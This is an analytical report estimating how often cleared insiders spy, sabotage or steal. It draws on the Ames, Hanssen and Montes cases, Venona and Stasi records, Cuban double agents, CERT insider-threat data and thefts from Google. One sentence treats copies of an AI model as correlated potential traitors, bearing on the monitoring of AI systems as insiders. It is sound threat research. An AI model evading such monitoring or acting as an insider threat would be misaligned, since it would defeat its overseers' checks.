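The CIA took almost nine years to catch Ames, but it knew within months that something was wrong. Soviet sources began to disappear soon after his first deliveries, and by the end of 1985 the division that ran them knew that the one traitor it had identified, Edward Lee Howard, could not have caused all the losses. Howard was a former employee who had fled that September. In November 1986 the division's counterintelligence chief listed 45 Soviet and East European cases that were compromised or in trouble.

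The search went slowly for several reasons, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sets out in detail:

- The task force that the CIA formed in October 1986 had four members, two of them retired officers who had come back to help. The CIA had not asked for people with training in investigation or financial review. The task force drew up no formal list of suspects.
- In early 1987 investigators heard that a Marine guard, Clayton Lonetree, had let the KGB into the US Embassy in Moscow. The task force spent months on this explanation, which turned out to be wrong. Ames, in Rome, wrote to the KGB that the Lonetree case would draw attention away from him.
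- The KGB spread false explanations. It had arrested sources contact Americans as though they were safe, and in June 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that five of the lost cases had failed through poor tradecraft. Analysts spent much of the next two years on that claim.
- The CIA had tightened access to new Soviet cases in January 1986, and some of the new cases survived. Some officials later concluded that the problem had gone away.
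- By 1988 one investigator was handling the whole inquiry into the losses, along with the review of the 90 employees.

Spies were harder to detect when their disclosures overlapped. Howard, Ames and Hanssen all gave the KGB information about American operations in 1985, and some of it was the same. Ames identified two KGB officers who were working for the FBI, Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin, and Hanssen confirmed both names four months later. Investigators could therefore blame one spy for losses that another had caused. Catching one spy can also leave another in place, as happened when Ames went to prison in 1994 and Hanssen stayed at the FBI for nearly seven more years.

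The FBI missed Hanssen for its own reasons. After learning in 1986 that Martynov and Motorin had been arrested, it formed a task force to find out whether one of its employees was a spy. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that poor control of documents made it impossible to tell which employees had known about the two men, so the task force investigated no one. In September 1987 the task force reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

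In the 1990s the FBI searched hard for a spy who was reportedly more damaging than Ames, but it assumed early on that he worked for the CIA. It pursued one CIA officer at length and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report on him, although senior managers doubted his guilt. The FBI later exonerated him. It did not investigate any of its own employees in that search until late 2000.

The FBI's case system let Hanssen look up his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians, and in 1999 he found the investigation into his own spying. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after someone had made an accusation. The inspector general concluded that an audit would have identified him as worth investigating.

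### What finally exposed them

The table lists the five long cases. The last column gives what first led investigators to the spy, as far as the public record shows.

| Spy | Began | Arrested | Years between | What led to the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | April 1985 | February 1994 | Almost 9 | Bank deposits that matched his meetings with a Soviet diplomat |
| Robert Hanssen | November 1979 | February 2001 | 21 | Information from the Russian side |
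| Ana Montes | Late 1984 | September 2001 | Almost 17 | Search for an unknown Cuban agent, joined to a colleague's old suspicion |
| Manuel Rocha | About 1981 | December 2023 | About 42 | Information that the FBI has not described |
| Alexander Yuk Ching Ma | March 2001 | August 2020 | 19 | Not public, though the FBI knew of his ties by 2004 |

In late 1989, a colleague who had known Ames's finances before his posting to Rome reported his new wealth. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary below $70,000. The inquiry stalled in 1990, when another CIA hunt for a spy took up the investigator's time. In 1991 the CIA and FBI set up a joint unit, which compared Ames's bank records with the dates of his lunches with Chuvakhin and found large cash deposits soon after the lunches. But the unit's final report, in March 1993, presented him only as one of 40 CIA employees who had known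 about the lost operations. The FBI opened its investigation of him that spring.

In late 2000 the FBI received information identifying Hanssen as a Russian spy. The inspector general's public summary does not describe the source, but published histories of the case say that a former Russian intelligence officer sold the FBI a file from Moscow. That year a Defense Intelligence Agency security official learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and he remembered the 1996 interview. Once investigators had the right name, they moved quickly. They arrested Hanssen after three months and Ames after about nine, and the Defense Department Office of the Inspector General calls the investigation of Montes from that point on a model of efficiency.

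In other cases, too, the lead came from outside the spy's own agency. John Walker's ex-wife reported him to the FBI (Charney and Irvin 2016, *The Psychology of Espionage*). Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB defector, described a former CIA employee whom investigators soon recognized as Howard. British police found the battle group's plan on a disk in the London home of the website's founder, and Abujihaad's former roommate told investigators about him after being arrested over a plot to attack a shopping mall.

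The FBI still depended on outsiders to detect spies in its ranks after the reforms that followed the Hanssen case. Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst, sent dozens of classified documents to opposition politicians in the Philippines. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that an inspector general found supervisors had been slow to act on employees' concerns about him. The FBI investigated aggressively only after another agency raised the alarm.

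### How many cases routine checks uncovered

No published study appears to give the share of spies whom routine security checks caught. PERSEREC's reports are the most likely source, but Herbig's tables in them cover how people began spying, what they passed and how they were punished, not how investigators discovered them. She notes that the government often withholds details that would reveal its methods, so a count from public sources might be misleading.

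The three inquiries do show how the checks performed in those cases:

- Ames took a polygraph examination in May 1986, a year after he began. The examiner noticed his reaction when asked whether a foreign service had approached him, accepted his explanation and passed him. FBI examiners who reread the charts in 1993 also saw signs of deception on questions about disclosing secrets.
- Hanssen never took a polygraph during his 25 years at the FBI and never had to file a detailed financial disclosure. His only background reinvestigation came in 1996, twenty years after he joined. It turned up warning signs that nobody resolved, and the investigators did not interview him.
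- Montes went through a reinvestigation in 1991 and passed a polygraph while she was working for Cuba.

None of these checks uncovered a spy, but three cases are not enough to estimate how often such checks succeed. Congress and the inspectors general examined these people because they had gone undetected for so long. If a routine check had stopped someone after a few weeks, there would have been no such inquiry, and that person might have lost their clearance without ever being publicly charged.

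In 1983 Howard made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination, and the CIA dismissed him. But it had already told him about its operations in Moscow as part of his training. He grew bitter, decided to retaliate, and is believed to have met the KGB in January 1985. Although the check succeeded in removing him from the workforce, he still knew about the operations. Cases like his are one reason rates for current employees miss some of the harm.

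Project Slammer, a US intelligence study described by Charney and Irvin, drew on interviews with 30 imprisoned spies and found that people usually do not consider espionage until they are already in a position of trust. If so, a background investigation before hiring would find little in most cases. Montes was an exception, because she had already been recruited as a spy when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency.

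Catching spies quickly seems to have depended more on watching the foreign governments they approached. Of the 209 people in the database, 54 failed before they passed anything. Many had walked into or telephoned embassies that the FBI was watching, or had dealt with FBI agents posing as foreign officers. Those methods catch people who make careless approaches. Ames avoided them because his visits to Soviet officials were part of his job, and Hanssen knew from his own work how the FBI watched the Russians.

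Routine checks may also deter some people from spying, and those people would not appear in a database of spies. Ames said after his arrest that he might not have started in April 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him most. Both men had reasons to blame the system, but Hanssen's behavior is consistent with his claim. He deposited thousands of dollars of KGB money in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

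## What opened archives show about spies who were never caught

To estimate how many spies the PERSEREC database misses, researchers need the records of the foreign intelligence services that ran them. Dividing the number of agents in those records by the number that the country they spied on had identified gives the number of true cases for each known one. Multiplying the American rate of 0.36 per million person-years by this ratio would correct it for undetected spies.

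No such records are open for Americans who began spying after 1990. Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, doubt that Russia will soon open the foreign intelligence archives of the KGB or Soviet military intelligence. Historians have had to work with Soviet cables from the 1940s, the surviving papers of the East German secret police, and the testimony of a Cuban officer who defected in 1987.

### Soviet cables from the 1940s

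In February 1943 the US Army set up a small program, later known as Venona, to read coded cables between Soviet missions in the United States and Moscow. The Soviet cipher was unbreakable in theory, but a procedural mistake let the code-breakers produce their first readable texts in 1946. In many of the cables, intelligence officers reported to their headquarters on the agents they were running. The code-breakers eventually read nearly 3,000 messages, which the government kept secret until 1995.

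Haynes and Klehr count 349 American citizens, immigrants and permanent residents in the cables who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. Officials could match fewer than half of them to a real name, and nearly 200 remained known only by cover names. Among these were Donald, a Navy captain, and Quantum, who was probably a scientist and had passed on atomic secrets. Officials assumed that some of these people still held sensitive jobs.

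The number of prosecutions was far smaller. Haynes and Klehr list six surnames: Coplon, Rosenberg, Greenglass, Fuchs, Soble and Soblen. The number of people prosecuted in the United States is also six, because a British court tried Klaus Fuchs, and Ethel Rosenberg stood trial with her husband. The government eased the rest out of their posts or otherwise cut them off from secrets. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, was a more valuable source than Greenglass but was never prosecuted. He withstood FBI questioning, and the only direct evidence against him was in the cables, which the government would not reveal in court.

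The ratio of true to known cases therefore depends on what "known" means. Officials identified roughly 150 to 174 of the 349 by name, a ratio of a little over 2. If only prosecutions count, the ratio is 349 / 6, or 58. PERSEREC's rules fall between these because they also count people who were never prosecuted if there is clear public evidence against them. Before 1995, much of that evidence came from defectors such as Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet spy who accused several dozen mid-level officials. If she accused about 40 people, adding the 6 who were prosecuted gives about 46 publicly known cases and a ratio between 7 and 8.

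Even the ratio of two depends on Soviet records. Haynes and Klehr credit the decrypted Venona cables with identifying most of the Soviet spies whom American counterintelligence uncovered between 1948 and the mid-1950s. Without the cables, investigators would have named fewer people.

The count of 349 must miss many agents, because the code-breakers read only a fraction of the traffic and Soviet officers also sent reports by courier and diplomatic mail. It could still be too high, because a covert relationship could amount to less than spying and officers writing to Moscow had some reason to exaggerate their success. An article on the reference site EncycloSearch gives a figure of just over 200 people whom the Soviet services claimed as assets or contacts, which would reduce the ratio for prosecutions from 58 to about 35.

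### East German agents in West Germany

The East German Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, ran agents in West Germany for 40 years. About 3,000 West Germans and West Berliners worked for it in the late 1980s, and about 12,000 over the whole period, according to Herbstritt's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik* (2017). The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs also gave the 3,000 figure in a talk summarized in Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2010). The Stasi's foreign intelligence arm alone had 1,550 agents in West Germany in 1989 and about 6,000 over the 40 years, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records.

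If the network stayed about the same size, these totals imply that agents worked for roughly ten years on average. Recruiting 12,000 agents in 40 years means 300 new ones a year, and dividing the 3,000 active at once by 300 gives ten years. The figures for the foreign intelligence arm give almost the same result. If the network was smaller in its early decades, the average was shorter. For caught Americans who passed something, a similar estimate from Herbig's ranges gives five to seven years. Stasi agents probably lasted longer because hardly anything stopped them until East Germany collapsed.

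The totals are estimates because the foreign intelligence arm destroyed almost its entire archive in the first half of 1990. Historians have relied on papers that survived in other departments, on card files and on the trials of the 1990s. In another talk, summarized in Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland Teil II* (2011), Müller-Enbergs said that the card files lack names beginning with La, Le and Li. They also list people who never worked for the Stasi, such as visitors to East Germany whose passports border guards had copied so that Stasi couriers could travel under the visitors' names.

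Between January 1991 and July 1997, after reunification, federal prosecutors investigated 7,099 people for spying for East Germany, according to Marxen, Werle and Schäfter (2007), in *Die Strafverfolgung von DDR-Unrecht*. Of these, 4,171 were East German citizens. The other 2,928 are close to Herbstritt's figure of about 3,000 West German agents under investigation. Prosecutors charged about 500 of the West Germans. Marxen and colleagues report 245 sentences against West Germans, 51 of them for more than two years in prison.

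Herbstritt studied the files of the 500 who faced charges and found that most had worked for the Stasi until the late 1980s. The statute of limitations protected agents who had stopped much earlier. The 500 should therefore be compared with the 3,000 agents active in the late 1980s, not with all 12,000. That gives six agents for each one charged and about twelve for each one sentenced. The 3,000 people investigated were probably not exactly the same group as the 3,000 active agents, since some had stopped years before and prosecutors surely missed some who were still active.

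These ratios reflect what prosecutors achieved once East Germany had collapsed and they could use its surviving papers. It is harder to establish how many agents West Germany caught before then. In November 1991 the government told the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that eight people were serving sentences for treason or work as foreign agents in cases brought by the federal prosecutor. One was serving life, and the lengths and end dates given for the other seven sentences put the start of each in March 1990 or later, after the Berlin Wall had fallen. Anyone serving a long sentence when the Wall fell should still have been on the list, unless the government had released or exchanged them. Eight prisoners are too few to calculate a ratio, but they suggest that West Germany had caught far fewer than one in six of the spies working against it while they were still active.

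### Adjusting the American rate

The table multiplies the known rate for cleared Americans by each of these ratios. The last two columns assume 4 million cleared people, and the final one also assumes spies work for ten years on average, as Stasi agents seem to have done.

| What counts as a known case | True cases per known case | True rate per million person-years | New spies per year | Spies at work at one time |
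|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials could name the person (Venona) | 2 | 0.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Prosecutors brought charges (West Germany) | 6 | 2.1 | 9 | 85 |
| A court imposed a sentence (West Germany) | 12 | 4.3 | 17 | 170 |
| Prosecutors brought charges (Venona) | 58 | 21 | 83 | 830 |

Six is a reasonable working figure, close to the ratio of 7 or 8 for wartime Soviet spies who were publicly known before 1995. It implies that about two in every million cleared Americans begin spying each year, or about 1 in 19,000 over a 25-year career. At any moment, about 1 in 47,000 cleared people would be spying.

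The ratio of 58 is probably too high for this purpose, because PERSEREC counts many people who were never prosecuted. It would mean that about 1 in 4,800 cleared Americans is a spy at any given time. West Germany had some 62 million people, so Stasi agents made up about 1 in 20,000 of its residents. Foreign services concentrate on people with access to secrets, so the share could be higher among cleared staff, but there is little other evidence that it is four times as high.

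The American count also includes people who would never appear in a foreign service's records, such as the 19 of 67 in PERSEREC's post-1990 group who failed before passing anything. Multiplying those failures by six makes little sense, because the ratio comes from agents who had reached a real service. If the cleared spies failed at the same rate as the whole group, about 27 of the 37 succeeded. Applying the ratio only to those 27 lowers the middle estimate from 2.1 to about 1.6 per million.

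### How far the two cases resemble a cleared workforce

Wartime Washington had the same kinds of jobs as a modern cleared workforce but much weaker security. The White House responded with indifference and skepticism when the FBI reported extensive Soviet spying in 1945 and 1946, and President Truman did not order comprehensive vetting of federal employees until March 1947. The Soviet Union was an ally during the war, and thousands of its officers, engineers and technicians came to the United States to arrange military aid. Most of its American spies were Communists, and leaders of the American Communist party helped Soviet intelligence to use them. Foreign intelligence services today have no comparable organization inside the United States. These conditions help explain why so many people spied, and a government that was barely looking for spies would also have missed more of them, so the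 wartime ratio may be too high for the present.

The West German agents were a mixed group, not a workforce. Herbstritt describes people aged from 16 to 80, including petty criminals, people who watched addresses, and businessmen who smuggled technology, along with conventional spies. Many had no secrets to guard, so no security office was watching them. Prosecutors may also have dropped minor cases that would never have counted as espionage by a cleared American.

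The Stasi also recruited differently from the services that bought American secrets. Its directives told officers to look for West Germans who would work out of political conviction, and Herbstritt found that most of the 500 had started from a conviction of some kind. About 15 percent had started for purely material reasons, and the Stasi had genuinely blackmailed only four. The Americans who began after 1990 were more often volunteers, and many of them wanted money. Volunteers are easier to catch than people whom a professional officer has chosen and trained, which is another reason to expect a lower ratio for Americans.

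The main reason to expect a higher ratio is that investigators in both cases had the adversary's own records. American officials could name nearly half the people in the cables only because they could read the cables, and German prosecutors had Stasi papers. Investigators looking for Americans who began spying after 1990 have had no comparable archive, although information from the Russian side exposed a few spies, including Hanssen. It is impossible to say whether this effect outweighs the reasons to expect a lower ratio. The evidence allows little more precision than a ratio between 2 and 12, which means a true rate of about 0.7 to 4.3 per million person-years.

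### The CIA's agents in Cuba

This calculation treats each betrayal as a separate event. The CIA's agents in Cuba seem to have failed almost all together.

Florentino Aspillaga, a major in Cuban intelligence, defected to American diplomats in Vienna on 6 June 1987. According to *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* (Anderson and Van Atta, 1988), he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s had been a double agent. Some had been loyal to Fidel Castro from the beginning, and the Cuban service had turned the others later.

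Brian Latell, a former US national intelligence officer for Latin America, later interviewed Cuban defectors for a book. He counted more than four dozen CIA spies whom the Cubans had turned, according to *Castro's Secrets*, a review of the book in a CIA journal (Coffey, 2012). Cuban intelligence also put forward its own people for the CIA to recruit. According to MercoPress (2012), Latell believes that Castro ran all four dozen personally.

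The claim that nearly all were double agents rests mostly on defectors. CIA sources told Anderson and Van Atta that Aspillaga had supplied enough names and dates to convince them. One doubtful former counterintelligence official told reporters that Aspillaga sounded more like a security officer who protected Cuban diplomats than a senior spy. Coffey calls Latell's book uneven. That summer, Cuban television broadcast a series in which double agents came forward to expose alleged American spies. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* reports that American officials dismissed the series as an attempt to endanger their diplomats and distract Cubans from problems at home. Time offered a simpler explanation, that Havana unmasked its own agents because Aspillaga had already exposed them.

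Aspillaga also promised to name 350 Cuban agents who had penetrated foreign governments. Ana Montes and Manuel Rocha were both working for Cuba at the time, but the FBI did not arrest Montes until 14 years later and Rocha until 36 years later. It is unclear whether Aspillaga knew of either one, but important spies can evidently remain in place after a defector shares what he knows.

The CIA had chosen its Cuban agents and relied on some of them for as long as 20 years. If it had thought each of 48 agents had a 1 in 10 chance of being false, it would have expected about five false agents. At those odds, if each agent's loyalty were independent of the others', the chance that half or more were false would be less than one in a hundred billion.

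The agents' loyalties were not independent, because the same adversary ran them all. Once Cuban officers understood how the CIA chose and contacted its agents, they could use that against the next recruit. One defector told Latell that when the Cubans learned whom a CIA officer was interested in, they would get to that person first. Comparing the agents' reports would not have helped the CIA much, since Havana could make their stories agree. Anderson and Van Atta's sources said that false information from the double agents reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

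An average rate does not show whether traitors are concentrated in a few groups. If a single opponent controlled everyone in two of 100 groups of 50 agents, and every agent in the other 98 were loyal, the overall rate would be 2 percent, the same as if every group had one traitor. But an officer who planned for one traitor per group would be wrong about all 100 groups. Testing 49 members of a group would reveal almost everything about the fiftieth, but it would reveal much less if the members made their decisions separately. Copies of one AI model raise the same problem because they share any flaw in that model.

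## Sabotage and data theft in companies

Most people who sabotage or steal from an employer act on their own initiative, so there is no adversary's archive to check the known cases against. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 such people. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them, or 14 percent, whereas about 41 percent of Americans who began spying after 1990 were recruited. Evidence about companies therefore has to come from court cases and company surveys.

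### The CERT case collection

CERT, the cybersecurity division of Carnegie Mellon University's federally funded Software Engineering Institute, began collecting insider cases with the US Secret Service in 2001. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, found the first cases by searching news archives and court databases, and added computer crimes that the Secret Service had investigated. They included an incident only if it happened in the United States, in a sector that the government regards as critical infrastructure, such as banking, telecommunications or public administration. They read court records and investigative reports, interviewed investigators and company staff, and answered several hundred questions about each case. They worked backward from the damage to the moment when the insider first had the idea.

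The Secret Service supplied 150 case files on incidents from 1996 to 2002. The collection had passed 700 cases by 2013 (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, *Spotlight On*) and 1,000 by 2015 (CERT Insider Threat Center, *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*). The guide's 2018 edition gives more than 1,500 cases, and the 2021 edition, by Gardner and colleagues, gives more than 3,000.

The collection therefore grew twentyfold in about 16 years, but this does not mean that insider crime increased. CERT kept searching for old and new cases, and it widened its criteria. For example, it had no particular focus on workplace violence in 2015 but had begun to add such cases by 2018.

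The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) warns that CERT counts only detected incidents, most of which led to criminal or civil action. Most of the cases behind the 2019 statistics went through federal criminal courts, so they probably overrepresent large losses and crimes that crossed state lines. The statistics also exclude cases settled out of court. For example, CERT describes but does not count the case of a technical manager at a computer manufacturer who sabotaged a product for five months and cost his employer more than $1 million. The company sued him and settled for $200,000.

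Some older cases do not meet the standard that CERT now describes, a conviction or a finding of liability. Of the 49 saboteurs whom Keeney and colleagues studied, 90 percent faced criminal charges, and 88 percent of those charged were found guilty or did not contest the charge, which is about four in five of the 49. One of the others was a city employee who deleted files after losing a promotion. The city let him resign, and prosecutors filed no charges.

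About 20 percent of the insiders in the 2019 statistics were contractors or worked for a business partner, and the status of another 7 percent was unknown. A company that counted all these incidents but divided them by its own number of employees would overstate its rate by about a quarter.

Researchers often test detection software on the CERT dataset, which is easy to confuse with this collection but is synthetic. Jurisic and Tomicic (2026) explain that synthetic data became the usual substitute for real records because companies rarely share them, for reasons of privacy and trade secrecy. The dataset's designers chose how many malicious insiders to include, so it cannot supply a base rate.

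### Three kinds of offender

*A Risk Mitigation Model* (Cappelli, Moore and Shaw, 2006) sorts 116 of the early cases into sabotage of computer systems, theft of confidential information and fraud. The three groups add up to 138 because some cases belong to more than one. The table describes the typical offender in each group.

| | Sabotage (54 cases) | Theft of information (40 cases) | Fraud (44 cases) |
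|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Former employees, mostly men | Current employees, mostly men | Current employees, half of them women |
| Job | Highly technical | Technical in over half of cases | Neither technical nor managerial |
| Leaving the firm | Had already left | Almost half had accepted another job | No link reported |
| Means | Hidden, shared or colleagues' accounts | Own account, and in half of cases someone else's too | Own account and ordinary commands |
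| Time and place | Remotely, outside working hours | At work, in working hours | At work, in working hours |
| How it came to light | System failure or irregularity | Mostly non-technical means, half by irregularity | Irregularity or non-technical means |

In all three groups, system logs usually showed investigators who was responsible.

The people in the fraud column gave a security office little reason to watch them. They used the access their jobs required, when they were supposed to be using it. Only their purpose was abnormal, and logs don't record purpose. Saboteurs behaved much more like outside hackers, and many had already left the company when they attacked.

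### Sabotage and dismissal

Keeney and colleagues give the most detailed figures on sabotage, from 49 cases. Some cases lacked some of these facts, so the percentages have slightly different denominators. At the time of the attack, 59 percent of the insiders were former employees or contractors. Of that group, 48 percent had been fired, 38 percent had resigned, and 7 percent had been laid off. The offenders were 96 percent male, with an average age of 32. Eighty-six percent had held technical jobs, with system administrators making up 38 percent.

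Fifty-seven percent of the insiders received system administrator access when they were hired, and another 33 percent had some other form of privileged access. Only 43 percent still had authorized access at the time of the attack. In 31 percent of cases, the employer had disabled the insider's access but the insider got in anyway. In the remaining 26 percent, the insider was no longer authorized but the employer had not disabled their access.

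In 61 percent of cases the insider relied on nothing more advanced than ordinary commands, information from other people or weak physical security. A third of the insiders used another person's username and password, and a fifth used an account they had secretly created. More than half attacked only by remote connection.

In one case from the Software Engineering Institute's supply chain collection, a subcontractor ran servers for a government agency. His employer offered him a permanent job, withdrew the offer after he failed a drug test, and dismissed him on a Friday without telling the agency. Over the weekend he logged in through an unauthorized account he had created earlier, disabled the server and changed the passwords. The agency's systems were down for 12 hours, and the attack cost $60,000. He went to prison for four months.

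Because sabotage is linked to dismissal, its base rate should be calculated separately for current employees and people who have recently left. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 150 leave each year. If former staff commit 59 percent of the sabotage, all of it within a year of leaving, then a person who has just left is about ten times as likely to commit it as a current employee (0.59 / 150 against 0.41 / 1,000). An average for the whole staff hides this difference and assigns the risk to people on the payroll, although it is greatest just after they leave.

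Most saboteurs had a grievance against their employer, and 84 percent acted at least partly out of revenge. But a grievance is a weak guide to who will commit sabotage unless one also knows how many innocent employees have one.

### Theft and departure

People who steal information also tend to be leaving the company, but they usually steal before they leave. Collins and colleagues studied 29 thefts of intellectual property, such as source code, formulas and engineering drawings, that benefited an organization outside the United States. Most of the insiders stole shortly before resigning or taking another job. Twenty-seven of the insiders were men, and 25 were known to work full time. More than 70 percent were scientists or engineers, compared with 21 percent in thefts that benefited American organizations. In 22 cases the beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth.

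The researchers knew what computer access the insider had in 21 cases:

- In 11, the insider had permission to see the stolen material.
- In 6, the insider had an account but no permission to see that material.
- In 4, the insider had no authorized account, and used bribery, stolen passwords or deception.

None of the insiders whose method was known used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw. Twenty-seven of the 29 tried to hide what they had done, for instance by lying in an exit interview. CERT chose these cases because a foreign organization benefited, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of all thefts benefit foreign organizations.

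Gardner and colleagues list the five most common ways insiders took information out of their organizations: email (141 incidents), removable media such as USB drives (90), paper (80), the web (61) and conversation (42). Paper and conversation make up almost 30 percent of the total for these five methods. Network monitoring software can't detect either, so a company that relies only on such software will miss some thefts, however good the software is.

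### Thefts from AI developers

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was committed by Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software for the data centers where Google trains its AI models. According to the federal indictment of March 2024, he began taking confidential files in May 2022. He copied their contents into a notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files. Between those dates, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer and he founded another start-up, without telling Google about either.

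In December 2023 Google noticed that Ding was uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted them. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing, so it searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to make it look as though Ding was at work. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, which means theft to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

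Ding resembles the thieves in the CERT collection in his job and his use of ordinary access, but not in his timing, since he started about 19 months before he resigned. Google found his early uploads only after learning something from outside its own systems, although its records already contained the evidence.

Other cases are closer to the usual pattern. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files before he left in January 2016. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets and received an 18-month sentence, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. This civil case would enter the CERT statistics only if a court found him liable.

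Google's parent company averaged roughly 130,000 employees from 2015 to 2024, or 1.3 million person-years. The two convictions give a known rate of about 1.5 per million person-years, about four times the rate for spying by cleared Americans. This is a rough minimum for convicted thieves, since there may be other convictions and most employees never had access to anything worth so much to a rival. As an estimate for other companies, the rate is biased upward, because Google was chosen for this example only because it had cases.

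### How long the offenses lasted

CERT's case descriptions show large differences in duration among the three types, which affect how many offenses are under way at once.

Sabotage does its damage quickly but can be prepared months in advance. *Insider Incidents in the Food and Beverage Industry* (Software Engineering Institute, 2019) describes a systems architect at a snack-food company who was demoted, planted a logic bomb (code that does nothing until a set date or event) and resigned two weeks after the demotion. The bomb went off three months later, on the anniversary of his hiring, and disabled more than 824 handheld devices used by sales and delivery staff. Cappelli and colleagues mention another logic bomb that sat unnoticed in a telecommunications company for six months.

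Thefts of information vary more widely. An executive's assistant at a beverage manufacturer took secret documents and a product sample over two months. In a case described by Collins and colleagues, a senior research engineer sold his employer's secrets to a foreign company for more than five years and received over $150,000. His employer found out by chance while interviewing a former employee of the foreign company for a job.

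Fraud lasted the longest. An accounting official at an agriculture and food company diverted customer payments for about ten years, stealing $3.1 million and causing more than $25 million in further losses. A sales executive at a food and beverage manufacturer submitted more than 200 false invoices, also over about ten years. CERT selected these extreme cases as examples. In a 2012 CERT study of American financial firms, fraud went undetected for about 32 months on average.

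If a company had as many new frauds as new thefts each year, and the frauds lasted 32 months and the thefts lasted two months, it would have 16 frauds under way for every theft.

### What caught offenders can show

When the 2005 sabotage study appeared, the security expert and writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Insider Threats* (Schneier, 2005) that it did not show how common such attacks were. He also gave little weight to its finding that most of the attackers were caught. The researchers had looked only at attacks that somebody noticed, so any conclusion about how often insiders get caught would be circular. He added that the bias varied by type of attack, since a broken network is much easier to notice than a theft, and he guessed that embezzlement was far more common than revenge.

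A reader replied in the comments that Keeney and colleagues had acknowledged this, writing that they could report only on known cases and that this limited how far anyone could generalize. They had also published a separate report on insiders in banks, where money was the usual motive. So Schneier was wrong to suggest that the researchers had not noticed the problem, but right that it affects their findings. Their general caution does not make any particular percentage more reliable.

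Differences in detection can greatly distort the apparent mix of insider crimes. Suppose companies suffer 100 acts of sabotage and 100 thefts, but notice 80 of the acts of sabotage and only 10 of the thefts. Even a complete record of the known cases would then put sabotage at 89 percent of insider crime, when its true share is half.

Some of the sabotage figures have the same circularity, though it is less obvious. System logs helped to identify the culprit in 70 percent of cases, but an insider who erased the logs, or used a colleague's account without leaving a trace, may never have been identified. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well logs identify insiders. Three-quarters of the insiders tried to conceal their identity, their actions or both, and the study includes only those who failed.

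The makeup of the sample also weakens the finding that people outside the security staff detected 71 percent of the incidents. A second reader of Schneier's post observed that the sample leaned toward very small organizations, which usually have no security staff.

The link between sabotage and dismissal holds up better. Companies may be somewhat worse at identifying saboteurs who still work for them, since a fired administrator is the obvious suspect, but the gap would have to be large to reverse the pattern. If companies identified half of the former employees responsible, they would have to identify fewer than 35 percent of the current ones before current employees became the majority of saboteurs.

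### What companies report

In surveys, companies can report incidents that never reached a court, but not incidents they did not notice.

CERT, the Secret Service and *CSO*, a magazine for security executives, began an annual survey called E-Crime Watch in 2004. Cappelli and colleagues report that 41 percent of participants had experienced an insider incident in the 2004 survey, 39 percent in 2005 and 55 percent in 2006. The 2004 survey had 500 respondents and the 2006 survey 434. With 434 respondents, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so a 16-point jump in one year is too large to be chance. Incidents may have become more common, but a change in who answered or in how they understood the question is at least as likely an explanation.

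The later results support that reading. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) shows 13 results from the same series, which ran until 2018 under a new name. They range from 34 to 55 percent and average 45, with no steady trend.

Respondents to the same surveys also reported who was behind electronic crimes. In 2004 the split was 71 percent outsiders and 29 percent insiders. Keeney and colleagues describe these as shares of the respondents who could identify a source, while Cappelli and colleagues label them shares of incidents. The incident description fits better, because the two figures add to 100 and 41 percent of participants had an insider incident that year. The insider share was 20 percent in 2005, 32 percent in 2006, 23 percent in the 2015 survey and 20 percent in the 2017 survey.

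Verizon publishes an annual report on security breaches that it and its partners have investigated or recorded. Unlike many surveys, the report separates deliberate misuse of access from honest mistakes. Verizon's *Insider Threat Report* (2019) attributes about 20 percent of the 53,308 incidents and nearly 15 percent of the 2,216 breaches in its 2018 data to misuse. A breach is an incident in which data was confirmed to have reached someone unauthorized. In Verizon's 2025 report, misuse accounted for about 6 percent of 12,195 breaches.

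That drop is not evidence that employees have become more honest, because the figure is a share of all breaches and falls when outside attacks increase, even if insiders behave as before. The organizations that supply Verizon's data also change from year to year. A breach report can show what kinds of breaches investigators are handling, but it does not count the people who could have caused one.

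The British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey uses a random sample of businesses, most of them small. In the 2025 edition, 43 percent had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, and phishing was by far the most common. In recent editions, only a few percent of the affected businesses reported unauthorized access by their own staff, a category that includes accidents. Roughly one business in 100 therefore reports such an incident in a year, compared with nearly half of the respondents to the American surveys.

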